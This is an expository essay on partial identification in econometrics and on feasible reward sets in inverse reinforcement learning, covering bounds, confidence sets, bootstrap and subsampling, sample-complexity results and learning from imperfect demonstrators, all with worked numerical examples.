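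An agent chooses among three options, a, b and c, in circumstances that vary from day to day. Under a candidate reward function, a alone is best on 50% of days, a and b tie for best on 30%, and b and c tie for best on 20%. The agent always takes a best option, but nobody knows how it breaks ties. Which frequencies of a, b and c could an observer see?

Zvi Artstein solved the general problem in 1983. Let X be the random set and P a distribution of outcomes. Some rule for picking one outcome from X produces P if and only if, for every set of outcomes K,

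P(K) ≤ Pr(X contains at least one member of K)

The inequality is necessary because the agent can take an option in K only on a day when at least one option in K is best. Artstein showed that these inequalities together are also sufficient. For outcomes in ordinary space, the inequality must hold for every compact set K. With three options, it only needs to be checked for six sets.

| K | Days on which K contains a best option |
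|---|---|
| a | 80% |
| b | 50% |
| c | 20% |
| a or b | 100% |
| a or c | 100% |
| b or c | 50% |

Suppose that the agent takes a on 40% of days, b on 45% and c on 15%. Each frequency is below its own limit, but b and c together make up 60% of days, above their joint limit of 50%, so the candidate reward function cannot be right. An observer who checked only single options would have kept it and obtained an outer set. Frequencies of 60%, 30% and 10% satisfy every inequality. The agent would produce them by taking a on a third of the days when a and b tie, and taking b and c equally often when those two tie.

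Repeating the check for every candidate parameter gives the sharp identified set, as Arie Beresteanu, Ilya Molchanov and Molinari showed for a broad class of models in 2011. The check is difficult because each set K adds an inequality, and there can be many such sets. Molinari discusses games in which firms decide whether to enter a market and several outcomes can be stable. Four firms have 16 possible combinations of entry decisions, which gives 65,534 inequalities for each configuration of observed market conditions. Most are redundant. In a smaller version with four firms of two types, applying the check directly gives 512 inequalities for each configuration, but 26 of them imply all the others. Federico Ciliberto and Tamer's simpler outer set uses 18, so checking the sharp set takes little more computation.

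A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its members. When the identified set is convex, its support function h describes it completely, where h(u) is the largest value of u·θ on the set for a direction u. Any linear quantity u·θ then ranges from −h(−u) to h(u). In the two-attribute example, the set is the segment from (1/3, 2/3) to (2/3, 1/3), and the quantity of interest has u = (5, −4). Then h(u) = 2 and h(−u) = 1, so the range is again [−1, 2].

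Support functions are useful because they turn averages of sets into averages of numbers. Suppose researchers know people's years of education but only the bracket that contains each person's income, and want the slope of the best-fitting straight line relating income to education. The slope is largest when everyone with above-average education is at the top of their income bracket and everyone with below-average education is at the bottom. An ordinary regression on these endpoints gives this largest slope, which is the support function's value in one direction. Swapping the endpoints gives the smallest slope.

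### Estimated bounds

The simplest way to estimate a bound is to replace each population quantity with its sample counterpart. This plug-in method works well for the survey because small errors in the shares cause small errors in the ends of the interval. It can fail badly when the restrictions almost determine some combination of unknowns.

Molinari gives an example with two unknowns in which θ1 can be anything from 0 to 6 and θ2 must be exactly 2. The data place an upper and a lower limit on θ2, each a straight line in θ1. In the population, both lines are flat at θ2 = 2. In a sample, each is slightly too high or too low and slightly tilted. If the lines cross, the estimated set keeps only the values of θ1 on one side of the crossing. If the upper limit is below the lower limit throughout, the estimated set is empty.

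If the errors are independent and equally large, as she assumes, the estimated restrictions keep the full range of θ1 in about 28% of large samples, part of it in about 45%, and none of it in about 28%. Collecting more data does not change these shares, because they depend on the size of the errors relative to the gap between the lines, and both shrink at the same rate. A linear program for the smallest θ1 is therefore discontinuous here, because an arbitrarily small tilt in the lines can move its answer from 0 to the middle of the range. An infeasible sample program also does not prove that the assumptions are false.

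Manski and Tamer's remedy is to keep every θ whose estimated criterion is within a small tolerance of its minimum. For the estimated set to approach the whole identified set, the tolerance must shrink as the sample grows, but more slowly than the sampling error in the criterion. Chernozhukov, Hong and Tamer showed that convergence is slower when the criterion is nearly flat just outside the identified set, because even values of θ some way outside it then raise the criterion too little to detect. The theory gives the rate at which the tolerance should shrink but not its value for a particular sample, and Molinari points out that the choice can therefore look arbitrary.

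Voronin's method estimates bounds without deliberately enlarging the identified set. It first solves a relaxed linear program that allows violations of the inequalities but penalises them. It then takes the inequalities that hold with equality at the solution, treats them as equations and solves for the bound. The penalty helps to select the right inequalities but does not enter the reported bound. For any fixed population whose identified set is non-empty and bounded, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the sample size. In simulations based on Thomas Holmes's 2011 work on the savings from placing stores close together, minimising violations, as Holmes had done, produced bounds that were too tight, while the tolerance method produced bounds that were too loose. Voronin's method avoided both problems.

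Voronin proves, however, that no estimator can be uniformly consistent without a further condition, meaning that at any sample size some population makes the error large. His condition rules out corners of the polyhedron where the restrictions are almost parallel, because a tiny error in two nearly parallel lines can move their crossing point a long way.

### Covering the set or covering the true value

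A confidence set for a partially identified parameter can be designed to contain either the whole identified set or the true value, wherever in the identified set that value lies, in at least 95% of samples. Guido Imbens and Manski drew attention to the difference in 2004.

In the survey of 1,000 people, the interval from roughly 0.45 to 0.71 covers the whole identified set because it extends 1.96 standard errors beyond each estimated end. Covering only the true share takes 1.645 standard errors, which shortens the interval by about 0.01. Fewer are enough because the true share cannot be at both ends of the set at once. If it is at the lower end, 0.48, the confidence interval misses it only when the estimated lower end is much too high. If the estimate is too low, the interval still covers the true share, because the upper end is far away.

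That argument fails when the identified set is narrow. Suppose 99.9% of people respond and about half say yes. The identified set is 0.001 wide, much less than the standard error of 0.016. Sampling errors in either direction can then exclude the true share, and the interval with 1.645 standard errors covers it only about 91% of the time. With ten million people instead of 1,000, the width would exceed six standard errors and coverage would return to 95%. But even at that sample size, a still higher response rate would push coverage below 95% again.

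A method is pointwise valid if its coverage approaches 95% for each fixed population, and uniformly valid if one sample size is large enough for all the populations under consideration. Using 1.645 is valid only pointwise. Imbens and Manski let the multiplier c depend on the width by solving

Φ(c + width/standard error) − Φ(−c) = 0.95

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. A width of zero gives c = 1.96, and a large width gives 1.645. Jörg Stoye later clarified when it is safe to use an estimated width in this way, and proposed testing first whether the two ends are close.

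Confidence regions are more often designed to cover the true value than the whole identified set, but that is not always the right aim. Marc Henry and Alexei Onatski argue that a policymaker who wants a decision that works throughout the identified set may need a region that covers all of it. In some problems there is no single true value to cover. When Manski and Molinari let people give ranges for how likely certain events were, many did. If someone's belief is "between 20% and 40%", researchers want to learn the range itself.

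### Test inversion, the bootstrap and subsampling

For general moment inequalities, researchers usually build a confidence set by test inversion. They take a candidate θ, multiply the sample criterion at θ by n, and compare the result with a critical value that it would exceed in at most 5% of samples if θ were the true value. If the result is larger than the critical value, they reject the candidate. The confidence set consists of every candidate they do not reject.

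Finding the critical value is the hard part. An inequality that holds by a wide margin at θ is rarely violated in a sample, while one that holds with equality is violated half the time. Treating every inequality as an equality is safe, but it can make the critical value much larger than necessary. If a test uses the largest of 100 independent, standardised violations, its critical value is about 3.28, compared with 1.645 if only one inequality matters. Researchers therefore discard inequalities that clearly hold by a wide margin. They can't do this perfectly, because they can't tell from the data whether a margin is exactly zero or about the size of the sampling error.

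The ordinary bootstrap finds critical values by imitating repeated sampling. It draws n observations from the sample with replacement, recomputes the estimate, and repeats this many times. Zheng Fang and Andres Santos showed that it can fail where the quantity of interest has a kink. For example, the lower bound max{0, μ}, where μ is an unknown mean, has a kink at μ = 0. Voronin treats this bound as the value of a small linear program in which two restrictions coincide when μ = 0.

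Suppose μ is 0. The estimated bound is the larger of 0 and the sample mean, so it is never too low. If the sample mean is one standard error above 0, the bootstrap means scatter around that value instead of 0, and about half of the recomputed bounds fall below the original estimate. The bootstrap therefore wrongly implies that the estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. A larger sample does not help, since the sample mean is at least one standard error above 0 in 16% of samples of any size.

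Subsampling draws far fewer observations each time, without replacement. With 10,000 observations and subsamples of 100, the standard error in a subsample is ten times as large. A sample mean one full-sample standard error above 0 is a tenth of a subsample standard error above 0, so the recomputed bounds behave almost as though the mean were exactly 0. After rescaling, they show nearly the right pattern of errors. However, the researcher has to choose the subsample size, and small subsamples discard information. Molinari reports that a modified bootstrap by Federico Bugni, Ivan Canay and Xiaoxia Shi rejects false values more often than subsampling does with reasonable subsample sizes.

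### One quantity from many unknowns

A researcher with a confidence set for many unknowns often wants an interval for just one of them. Projection gives an interval that runs from the smallest to the largest value of that unknown in the set. This interval is valid but can be needlessly wide. Molinari considers ten point-identified coefficients with independent errors. An interval designed for one coefficient extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, while the projected interval extends 4.28. Making the projected interval as short as the direct one would take almost five times as much data.

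The waste arises because the joint set protects against errors in all ten coefficients at once. Profiling avoids this by testing one value of the quantity of interest at a time. The researcher finds the best-fitting θ among those that give this value, and rejects the value only if that θ fits poorly. In the two-attribute example, only θ1 = 4/9 makes (5, 0) and (0, 4) equally valuable, so no search is needed. With ten attributes, infinitely many sets of weights would make two options equally valuable, so the researcher has to search among them.

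Belloni, Bugni and Chernozhukov (2018), in *Subvector Inference in PI Models with Many Moment Inequalities*, develop profiling for models that may have far more inequalities than observations. For each value of the quantity of interest, they find the θ whose worst standardised violation is smallest. A simple bootstrap of this minimum fails even with two inequalities, because it treats every θ in the search, including many that violate the inequalities, as though it satisfied them all exactly. Searching over too many candidates makes the bootstrap minimum and the critical value too small, so the test rejects true values too often. Belloni and colleagues correct this by keeping part of each estimated violation in the bootstrap.

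### Which methods scale

Closed-form bounds take little more computation than two ordinary estimates, whatever the sample size. Searching for the zero set of a criterion function takes far more. A grid with 20 values for each of ten unknowns has about ten trillion points, and test inversion may need a separate bootstrap at each point. Molinari calls even eight or ten unknowns extremely challenging for this reason. Ciliberto and Tamer handled about 20 unknowns and tens of thousands of inequalities with a random search that kept the acceptable values it visited. Xiaohong Chen, Timothy Christensen and Tamer handled 46 unknowns in a study of trade by simulating from a distribution built on the criterion.

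Researchers who need only one number can often skip the search. *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, 2026) finds each end of the interval for that number with a single constrained optimisation, and reports that this remains feasible with many states. Its work on firms entering and leaving markets uses subsampling.

Linear programs scale best among the methods that need an optimisation. A world with ten states and four actions has 40 unknown rewards, which is far too many for a grid but few for a linear-programming solver. Quantifying the sampling error used to be the slowest step, but Voronin reports that in his simulations his confidence procedures have reliable coverage and run between 100 and 10,000 times faster than test inversion.

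Budanova and Mbakop (2026), in *Inference on Linear Programs via Feasibility Testing*, keep test inversion but exploit the linear structure. For each candidate value of the bound, they test whether a system of linear inequalities has a solution. Existing tests can be nearly powerless when the solutions may be arbitrarily large, because a small error in a coefficient, multiplied by a very large unknown, can hide any contradiction. Budanova and Mbakop therefore estimate a box large enough to contain a solution if there is one, and search only inside it. Their method requires only that the bound be finite, and the resulting intervals shrink towards the true bound in proportion to 1/√n.

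Budanova and Mbakop achieve uniform validity when the researcher knows limits on the relevant unknowns in advance, but each bootstrap repetition then requires solving a nonconvex quadratic program, which can be slow with many unknowns. They present this version as proof that uniform validity is possible rather than as a practical tool. For sets of reward functions, the number of observations of behaviour needed for a given accuracy depends on which inequalities the behaviour implies.

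## Rewards under which the observed behaviour is optimal

If an agent always acts optimally, each action it passes over implies an inequality that the agent's reward function must satisfy. The reward functions that satisfy all these inequalities form the feasible reward set, which is the identified set for this behavioural model. Ng and Russell characterised it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* by asking when deviating from the observed policy would increase the agent's expected return.

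### No single deviation pays

Suppose the agent follows a policy π that prescribes one action in each state. Let Q and V be the action values and state values of π. If the agent deviates once, by taking action a in state s and then going back to π, it earns Q(s, a) instead of V(s). The policy is optimal from every state exactly when

Q(s, a) ≤ V(s) for every state s and every action a

If a single deviation from π raised the agent's value, the agent could make it every time it reached that state and do better than π, so an optimal policy must satisfy the inequalities. The converse is less obvious, because a better policy might depart from π in many states. Suppose that no single deviation raises the agent's value, and consider an agent that acts arbitrarily for n steps and then follows π. Its last departure from π is a single deviation, so replacing it with π's action can't lower the agent's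 value. The same then holds for the departure before that, and so on back to the first, so the agent does no better than π. Actions after step n change the agent's value by at most a constant multiple of γⁿ, which vanishes as n grows, so no policy does better than π.

Each inequality is linear in the reward. For a fixed policy, V(s) is a weighted sum of the rewards, and the weights depend only on the policy, the transitions and γ, all of which the observer knows.

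Ng and Russell originally stated the condition for rewards that depend only on the state. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives this version from the Bellman equation. The immediate reward is the same whichever action the agent takes, so it drops out of the comparison. What remains is that the chosen action must lead, on average, to next states at least as valuable as those that any other action leads to. In matrix form,

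(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a

where R lists the rewards of the states, P_π holds the transition probabilities under π, and P_a holds those for an agent that takes action a everywhere. Multiplying R by the inverse matrix gives the value of each state.

### The set in the two-state world

Suppose the agent in the two-state world moves when it is in A and stays when it is in B, with γ = 0.9. Once in B it collects r(B, stay) for ever, so V(B) = 10 r(B, stay) and V(A) = r(A, move) + 9 r(B, stay). Staying once in A does not pay if r(A, stay) + 0.9 V(A) ≤ V(A), which gives

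r(A, stay) ≤ 0.1 r(A, move) + 0.9 r(B, stay)

Moving once out of B does not pay if r(B, move) + 0.9 V(A) ≤ V(B), which gives

r(B, move) + 0.9 r(A, move) ≤ 1.9 r(B, stay)

Two inequalities in four unknowns leave a four-dimensional region. It contains reward functions that describe very different agents.

| Agent | r(A, stay) | r(A, move) | r(B, stay) | r(B, move) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes staying in B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
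| Also enjoys the move from A to B | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Hates the move but puts up with it | 0 | −5 | 1 | 0 |
| Cares about nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the other three rewards are as in the first row, r(A, move) can be anything from −9 to about 2.1. Below that range the agent would stay in A forever, and above it the agent would keep returning to A to make the move again.

Any feasible set of this kind is a convex cone. If two reward functions satisfy the inequalities, so does their sum, and so does any positive multiple of either. The cone contains every constant reward function, including zero, because an agent that gets the same reward whatever it does has no reason to deviate. The inequalities therefore don't fix, or even bound, any individual reward. If the observer assumes that all rewards lie in a common range, each can still take any value in it, since the constant reward functions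 alone cover the range.

The inequalities exclude many reward functions, such as one that rewards only staying in A. If the reward depends only on the state, both inequalities reduce to r(A) ≤ r(B), so the observer learns that B is at least as good as A. This is more informative than the four-dimensional region, but only because the observer has ruled out any reward for moving or staying as such.

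Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, introduced an explicit form for the members of the set. To construct one, choose any number V(s) for each state and a non-negative penalty x(s, a) for each action the agent does not take, and let

r(s, a) = V(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′) − x(s, a), summing over the next states s′

with no penalty for the actions it does take. Every choice gives a reward function in the set, and every member arises this way. The first row of the table comes from V(A) = 9, V(B) = 10 and penalties of 0.9 for staying in A and 1.9 for moving out of B. Changing V while keeping the penalties is what the literature calls potential shaping. Softmax behaviour would reveal the penalties and leave only V free, whereas optimal behaviour shows only that the penalties are not negative.

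### Rewards as directions

The same set has a geometric description. For each policy, let d(s, a) be the expected discounted number of times the agent takes action a in state s, multiplied by 1 − γ so that the values sum to 1. These values form the policy's occupancy measure, d. The policy's expected total discounted reward is the sum of r(s, a) d(s, a) over all states and actions, divided by 1 − γ, so two policies with the same occupancy measure have the same expected total reward under any r.

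For an agent that starts in A, the deterministic policies of the two-state world give three occupancy measures.

| Policy | A, stay | A, move | B, stay | B, move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Move in A, stay in B | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Move in both | 0 | 0.526 | 0 | 0.474 |

Randomised policies fill in the triangle between these three points. In a larger world, the achievable occupancy measures form a polytope whose corners are the occupancy measures of deterministic policies. Its defining equations balance the flow through each state. The total frequency of a state equals (1 − γ) times the probability of starting there, plus γ times the frequency of steps leading into it.

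A reward function defines a direction in this space, and an optimal agent's occupancy measure lies as far in that direction as the polytope allows. The observed occupancy measure d_e is optimal exactly when r·d_e ≥ r·d for every achievable d. The reward functions r that satisfy this condition form the normal cone of the polytope at d_e. Comparing the second row of the table with the first and third rows gives the two inequalities derived above.

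A deterministic policy is optimal under many rewards because a corner is the farthest point in many directions. If the observer sees the agent sometimes stay in A and sometimes move, d_e lies on an edge of the triangle, and only reward directions at right angles to that edge can make the behaviour optimal. The first inequality then becomes an equation. The same equation holds whether the agent stays 1% of the time or 50%, because an optimal agent takes an action with positive probability only if that action ties for best.

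Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, write the feasible set as a linear program. A reward function r belongs to it if there are numbers v(s), one for each state, such that

v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′) for every s and a

(1 − γ) Σ μ(s) v(s) = r·d_e

where μ(s) is the probability of starting in s. The inequalities make v an upper limit on what any policy can earn, and the equation requires the observed behaviour to reach that limit. Everything is linear in r and v together, so a solver can find the smallest and largest value of any weighted sum of rewards. Since a cone extends for ever, the observer first has to fix a scale. Kim and colleagues require the rewards to be non-negative and to sum to 1. This excludes the zero reward but keeps a constant one.

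### Ties and unvisited states

So far the observer has known only that every action the agent takes is optimal. An observer who also knows that the agent takes every optimal action learns more, because any action the agent never takes must then be strictly worse. Skalse and colleagues call a policy of this kind maximally supportive and prove that it determines the reward function up to optimality-preserving transformations. Replacing a reward function r₁ with r₂ is such a transformation if some function Ψ of the state satisfies

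r₂(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) Ψ(s′) ≤ Ψ(s) for every s and a

with equality exactly when a is optimal under r₁. (They let the reward depend on the next state as well, in which case r₂(s, a) stands for its average.) Here Ψ is the value function of the new reward function, and the condition on equality ensures that the old and the new reward function have the same optimal actions.

In the two-state world, this assumption makes both inequalities strict, which excludes all constant rewards, including zero. The practical gain is small because a reward of 0.000001 for staying in B and nothing otherwise still fits, so the set contains reward functions arbitrarily close to zero. The assumption is also strong, since a person with two equally good routes to work may always take the same one.

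Skalse and colleagues show that the set of all optimal policies determines the reward function up to the same transformations as a maximally supportive policy does. An observer who only wants an optimal policy for the same environment can therefore use any reward function compatible with a maximally supportive policy.

States that the agent never visits enlarge the set. Suppose the agent in the two-state world starts in B and stays there. The observer learns nothing about what it would do in A, so the first inequality no longer applies. One might expect the rewards in A to be completely free, but they must not be so high that the agent would leave B to collect them. The requirement is now

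r(B, move) + 9 r(A, stay) ≤ 10 r(B, stay)

together with the second inequality from before. If r(B, stay) is 1 and the rewards for moving are 0, r(A, stay) can be as high as 1.11, compared with 0.9 when the observer also sees the agent move out of A. Between 0.9 and 1.11, an agent that found itself in A would stay there, but it would not be worth leaving B to get there. Skalse and colleagues prove the general version. The optimal actions in unvisited states are unconstrained, but the rewards for entering those states may have to compensate for what the agent could earn there.

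### From one reward to the whole set

Early IRL researchers needed a single reward function because the next step was usually to train a policy with it, and the zero reward would have been useless for this. They therefore added a second criterion. Some used maximum entropy, which selects the most random distribution of behaviour that matches the statistics of the demonstrations, and others used the wide margin that Ng and Russell preferred.

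A wide margin can be defined in several ways, and the choice can change the inferred reward. Suppose all rewards in the two-state world lie between −1 and 1, and the margin in each state is the value the agent would lose by deviating once. Maximising the sum of the two margins gives r(A, move) = −1, while maximising the smaller margin gives r(A, move) = +1. Under both rules, r(B, stay) is 1 and the other two rewards are −1. From the same behaviour, an observer using the first rule would report that the agent dislikes moving from A to B, and an observer using the second would report that it likes doing so.

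Such disagreements do not matter if the only goal is to imitate the agent in the same environment. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) proves that its method produces a policy that performs almost as well as the expert under the expert's unknown reward function, even though the method may never recover that function.

Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues wanted rewards that could be transferred to other environments, where the choice between candidates does matter. They studied the whole feasible set and analysed how errors in the observer's knowledge of the policy and the environment affect it. This postpones the choice of a reward function, but the set can be estimated without a rule for making that choice.

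### How many observations the set requires

An observer who has to estimate the transitions gets them slightly wrong, which introduces error into the feasible set. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli, 2023) measures this error by the Hausdorff distance between the true and estimated sets. This is the largest distance from any reward function in either set to the closest one in the other set. The distance between two reward functions is the largest difference between their values for any one state and action. A small Hausdorff distance means that the estimated set neither misses a region of feasible rewards nor includes a region far from any of them.

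The tasks last H steps, without discounting, and the rewards lie between −1 and 1 and can differ from step to step. If the observer knows which actions the agent takes, the Hausdorff distance between the true and estimated sets of rewards is at most 2ρ/(1 + ρ). Here ρ is at most H times the largest error in the estimated transitions, measured by summing the absolute errors in the probabilities of all next states. With ten steps and an error of 0.01, the sets are at most about 0.18 apart.

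This continuity depends on letting the reward vary freely with the state, action and step. A small change in an action's reward can then offset a small error in where the action leads. Seemingly harmless restrictions on the reward can prevent this. Suppose the reward depends only on the state, and the agent prefers an action that leads to a state G with probability 50.1% to one that leads there with probability 50%. Otherwise both lead to a state F. The observer concludes that G is at least as good as F. If the observer misestimates 50.1% as 49.9%, the conclusion reverses, and the true and estimated feasible sets are at least 1 apart, however small the error. Metelli and colleagues give similar examples for rewards that must be the same at every step and for rewards under which the observed action must be better than the alternatives by a stated margin. With the margin requirement, the estimated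 set can be empty.

Their main result concerns an observer who can try any action in any state at any step and see where it leads. For the estimated set to be within ε of the true set with probability at least 1 − δ, the number of trials must, in the hardest worlds with S states and A actions, be at least proportional to

(H³SA/ε²) × (log(1/δ) + S)

A simple method that tries every action equally often needs no more than this many trials, up to logarithmic factors. Halving ε quadruples the number of trials, and doubling the number of actions doubles it. Doubling the horizon multiplies it by eight, or by four if the transitions are the same at every step. The number of states, S, appears twice in the formula, so for a fixed δ the number of trials grows with the square of S when S is large.

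The second factor of S comes from estimating the whole set. In 2021, Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues used a weaker measure of distance, which compares the sets using only one reference reward function from each. For discounted tasks, they needed on the order of SA/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) trials, which has only one factor of S. With one reference reward function, the observer has to estimate the average value of the next state accurately for only one value function. The Hausdorff distance covers every reward function, and so every value function, which requires an accurate estimate of the entire distribution of next states.

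These formulas describe how the number of trials required grows, but they are a poor guide to how many a particular project needs. With ten states, four actions, twelve steps, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the 2023 lower bound is about 29,000 trials, while the upper bound for the simple method is about seven billion. The two bounds grow at nearly the same rate but have very different constants. Dependence on S is also a serious obstacle when there are very many states. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) finds that earlier algorithms for the feasible set do not scale to such problems, and instead studies environments where a limited number of features describe each state and action.

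### Working from recorded data

In most applications the observer cannot try out actions and has only a fixed set of recordings. For this case, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, redefine the feasible set to require that the agent's policy be optimal from its starting states rather than from every state. The observer then does not need to know what the agent would do in states it never reaches, as in the example of the agent that starts in B.

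But the observer also has to know where the untaken actions lead. Suppose the agent starts in A, moves to B and stays there, and the observer has only a recording of this. The recording does not show where the other button in either state leads. Suppose also that r(A, move) = 0 and r(B, stay) = 1, so that V(A) = 9 and V(B) = 10. If the other button in A leads back to A, pressing it once gains the agent nothing as long as its reward is at most 0.9. If it leads to B, its reward must be at most 0.

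Recording more of the same behaviour cannot determine the true feasible set, because it does not show what the unobserved actions do. Lazzati and colleagues therefore define two sets. The inner set contains the reward functions that fit the behaviour whatever the unobserved actions do, and the outer set contains those that fit it under at least one possibility for what those actions do. The true feasible set lies between the two.

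| Reward | Surely feasible | Undecided | Surely infeasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other button in A | up to 0 | 0 to 0.9 | above 0.9 |
| Other button in B | up to 1 | 1 to 1.9 | above 1.9 |

Lazzati and colleagues prove that these are the tightest inner and outer sets that such data can support. They also prove that if the data come only from the expert, every reward function in the inner set gives the expert's action at least as high an immediate reward as any other action in the same state, as the table illustrates. This is because an unobserved action might lead to the same place as the expert's action, in which case only the immediate rewards would differ. From such data, the observer can therefore never be sure that the agent is giving up immediate reward for later reward, which is often what one wants to learn from a reward function. Data on where the other actions lead can remove this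 limitation. For example, an observer who knew that the other button in A leads back to A could raise the surely feasible limit there from 0 to 0.9.

Such data can come from a second, more exploratory agent. The observer needs enough of the expert's trajectories to see every state the expert visits, and that number does not depend on the desired accuracy. If the expert reaches its rarest state in 1% of trajectories, about 460 trajectories are enough to see that state at least once with 99% probability. The number of exploratory trajectories needed does depend on accuracy, and grows in proportion to 1/ε².

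With a finite sample, even the estimated inner set may contain infeasible reward functions. Lazzati and colleagues' algorithm PIRLO avoids this by considering all transition probabilities close to the estimated ones. It removes from the inner set any reward function that is infeasible under some of them, and adds to the outer set any that is feasible under some. With high probability, the true feasible set then lies between the two estimates. This requires a larger sample, with an additional term that grows with H⁶. An observer can then use the two estimates to classify a reward function proposed by another method as feasible, infeasible or undecided. Lazzati and colleagues ran this check on several human-interpretable rewards, using recordings of highway driving.

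### Imperfect demonstrators

People and machines rarely act optimally, and a single mistake can exclude the true reward function from the feasible set. One response is to allow for mistakes of limited size. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) studies how many samples an observer needs when it has data from suboptimal experts as well as an optimal one. Kim and colleagues do not use an optimal expert.

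They define the loss of a demonstrator with occupancy measure d under a reward function r as the largest r·d̃ that any policy could achieve, minus r·d. The observer states an upper limit ε_k on the loss of each demonstrator k. The feasible set then consists of the reward functions under which every demonstrator stays within its limit:

loss(r, d_k) ≤ ε_k for every k

If there is a single demonstrator and ε_k = 0, this is the set of rewards under which the observed behaviour is optimal. Otherwise the equation is relaxed, but the problem is still a linear program. The observer needs only one list of state values v for all the demonstrators, because the best achievable total does not depend on who is demonstrating.

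Each new demonstrator can only remove reward functions from the set. It removes at least one exactly when some reward function still in the set would give the newcomer a loss above its stated limit. Kim and colleagues also give a sufficient condition that is easier to check. Let α be the share of the newcomer's occupancy measure that falls on state-action pairs no earlier demonstrator has visited, and N the number of pairs that earlier ones have visited. The set shrinks if

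ε′ < α/N

where ε′ is the newcomer's limit. The proof considers a reward function that pays 1/N on every pair already visited and nothing elsewhere. All the earlier demonstrators are optimal under it, but the newcomer loses α/N.

Kim and colleagues prove two theorems on when the set is close to the one an optimal demonstrator would have provided. They measure closeness by the optimal policy's largest loss under any reward function in the set. The first theorem bounds this loss by the sum of two terms. One is the distance between the optimal occupancy measure and some weighted average of the demonstrators' occupancy measures, and the other is the average of the demonstrators' limits under the same weights. The bound is useful only if the demonstrators are nearly optimal on average.

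The second theorem allows all the demonstrators to be poor. Suppose that a wrong reward function r̃ gives the optimal policy a loss of more than δ. Excluding r̃ requires a reward function r′ under which the optimal policy really is optimal, and a demonstrator whose loss under r′ is within δ of its stated limit. Going from r′ to r̃ must also increase the optimal policy's reward by more than the demonstrator's. The demonstrator's loss was already close to its limit under r′, so under r̃ it exceeds that limit. If every wrong reward function can be excluded in this way, the remaining loss is at most δ. Different demonstrators can exclude different reward functions, so people who are each good at one part of a task can together suffice.

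Kim and colleagues compare their method with a maximum-entropy method, which fits a single reward function to all the demonstrations together. They consider a choice between two options, where one demonstrator almost always picks the better option and many others always pick the worse one. They prove that with enough poor demonstrators, the maximum-entropy estimate favours the worse option, even though the method treats those demonstrators as noisier. Under Kim and colleagues' method, demonstrators with a limit of 1 exclude no reward functions, no matter how many such demonstrators there are.

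The first experiment uses a grid of 20 × 20 cells with a goal in one corner and 20 portals that each lead from one cell to another. The demonstrators know only some of the portals and take the best route that ignores the rest. For each demonstrator, the observer sees 100 trajectories of 40 steps. Since the feasible set contains many reward functions, the method selects the one under which the demonstrators outperform a weak comparison policy by the widest margin. The table shows the optimal policy's average loss under the selected reward function, over 20 random maps.

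| Demonstrators | Method | With 1 demonstrator | With 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number k knows k portals | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Number k knows k portals | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows one portal | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knows one portal | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The last demonstrator in the first arrangement knows every portal and is optimal, so the result of 0.002 is not surprising. The second arrangement tests the second theorem better because no demonstrator in it becomes good. The loss still falls to about a ninth of its starting value.

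In the second experiment, Kim and colleagues trained a language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to score solutions to arithmetic problems that require one to five calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". Each of five demonstrators knew one tool and wrote a placeholder for the others. The researchers trained the model on 2,000 problems, then used 200 others to measure how often it scored a correct solution above one with a single wrong tool name. Averaged over 10 runs, this share rose from 0.637 with one demonstrator to 0.752 with all five. The maximum-entropy method averaged 0.323, worse than the 0.5 that they assign to a constant reward.

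In both comparisons, the feasible-set method has the advantage of a comparison policy, which the maximum-entropy method lacks. In the arithmetic task, the comparison solutions consist entirely of placeholder calls, so rewarding whatever distinguishes the demonstrators' solutions from these would favour correct tool names even without the limits on the demonstrators' losses. The experiment therefore does not show how much of the improvement comes from those limits.

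### Knowing how imperfect they are

The approach assumes that the observer knows a limit on each demonstrator's loss. This is awkward because the loss depends on the reward function the observer is trying to find. To see how badly this can go wrong, suppose that agents choose repeatedly between x and y, that the rewards are non-negative and sum to 1, and that the true rewards are 1 for x and 0 for y. A careful demonstrator picks x 90% of the time and a careless one 10%, so their true losses are 0.1 and 0.9.

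| Limit for careful one | Limit for careless one | Values of r(x) that remain | Truth included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.44 to 1 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.22 to 1 | Yes |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.44 to 0.56 | No |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 to 0.56 | No |

A limit that is too loose makes the set larger than necessary, while one that is too strict excludes the true reward function. The second problem occurs in the last row, where the observer has confused the two demonstrators and is left mostly with reward functions that favour y.

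The demonstrations would not reveal that the observer had set the limits on the demonstrators' losses too low. In many models, contradictory assumptions eventually produce an empty set, but here the set always contains the constant rewards. Under a constant reward, every policy is optimal and every demonstrator's loss is zero, so a constant reward satisfies any limits, even if the observer assumes that every demonstrator is optimal.

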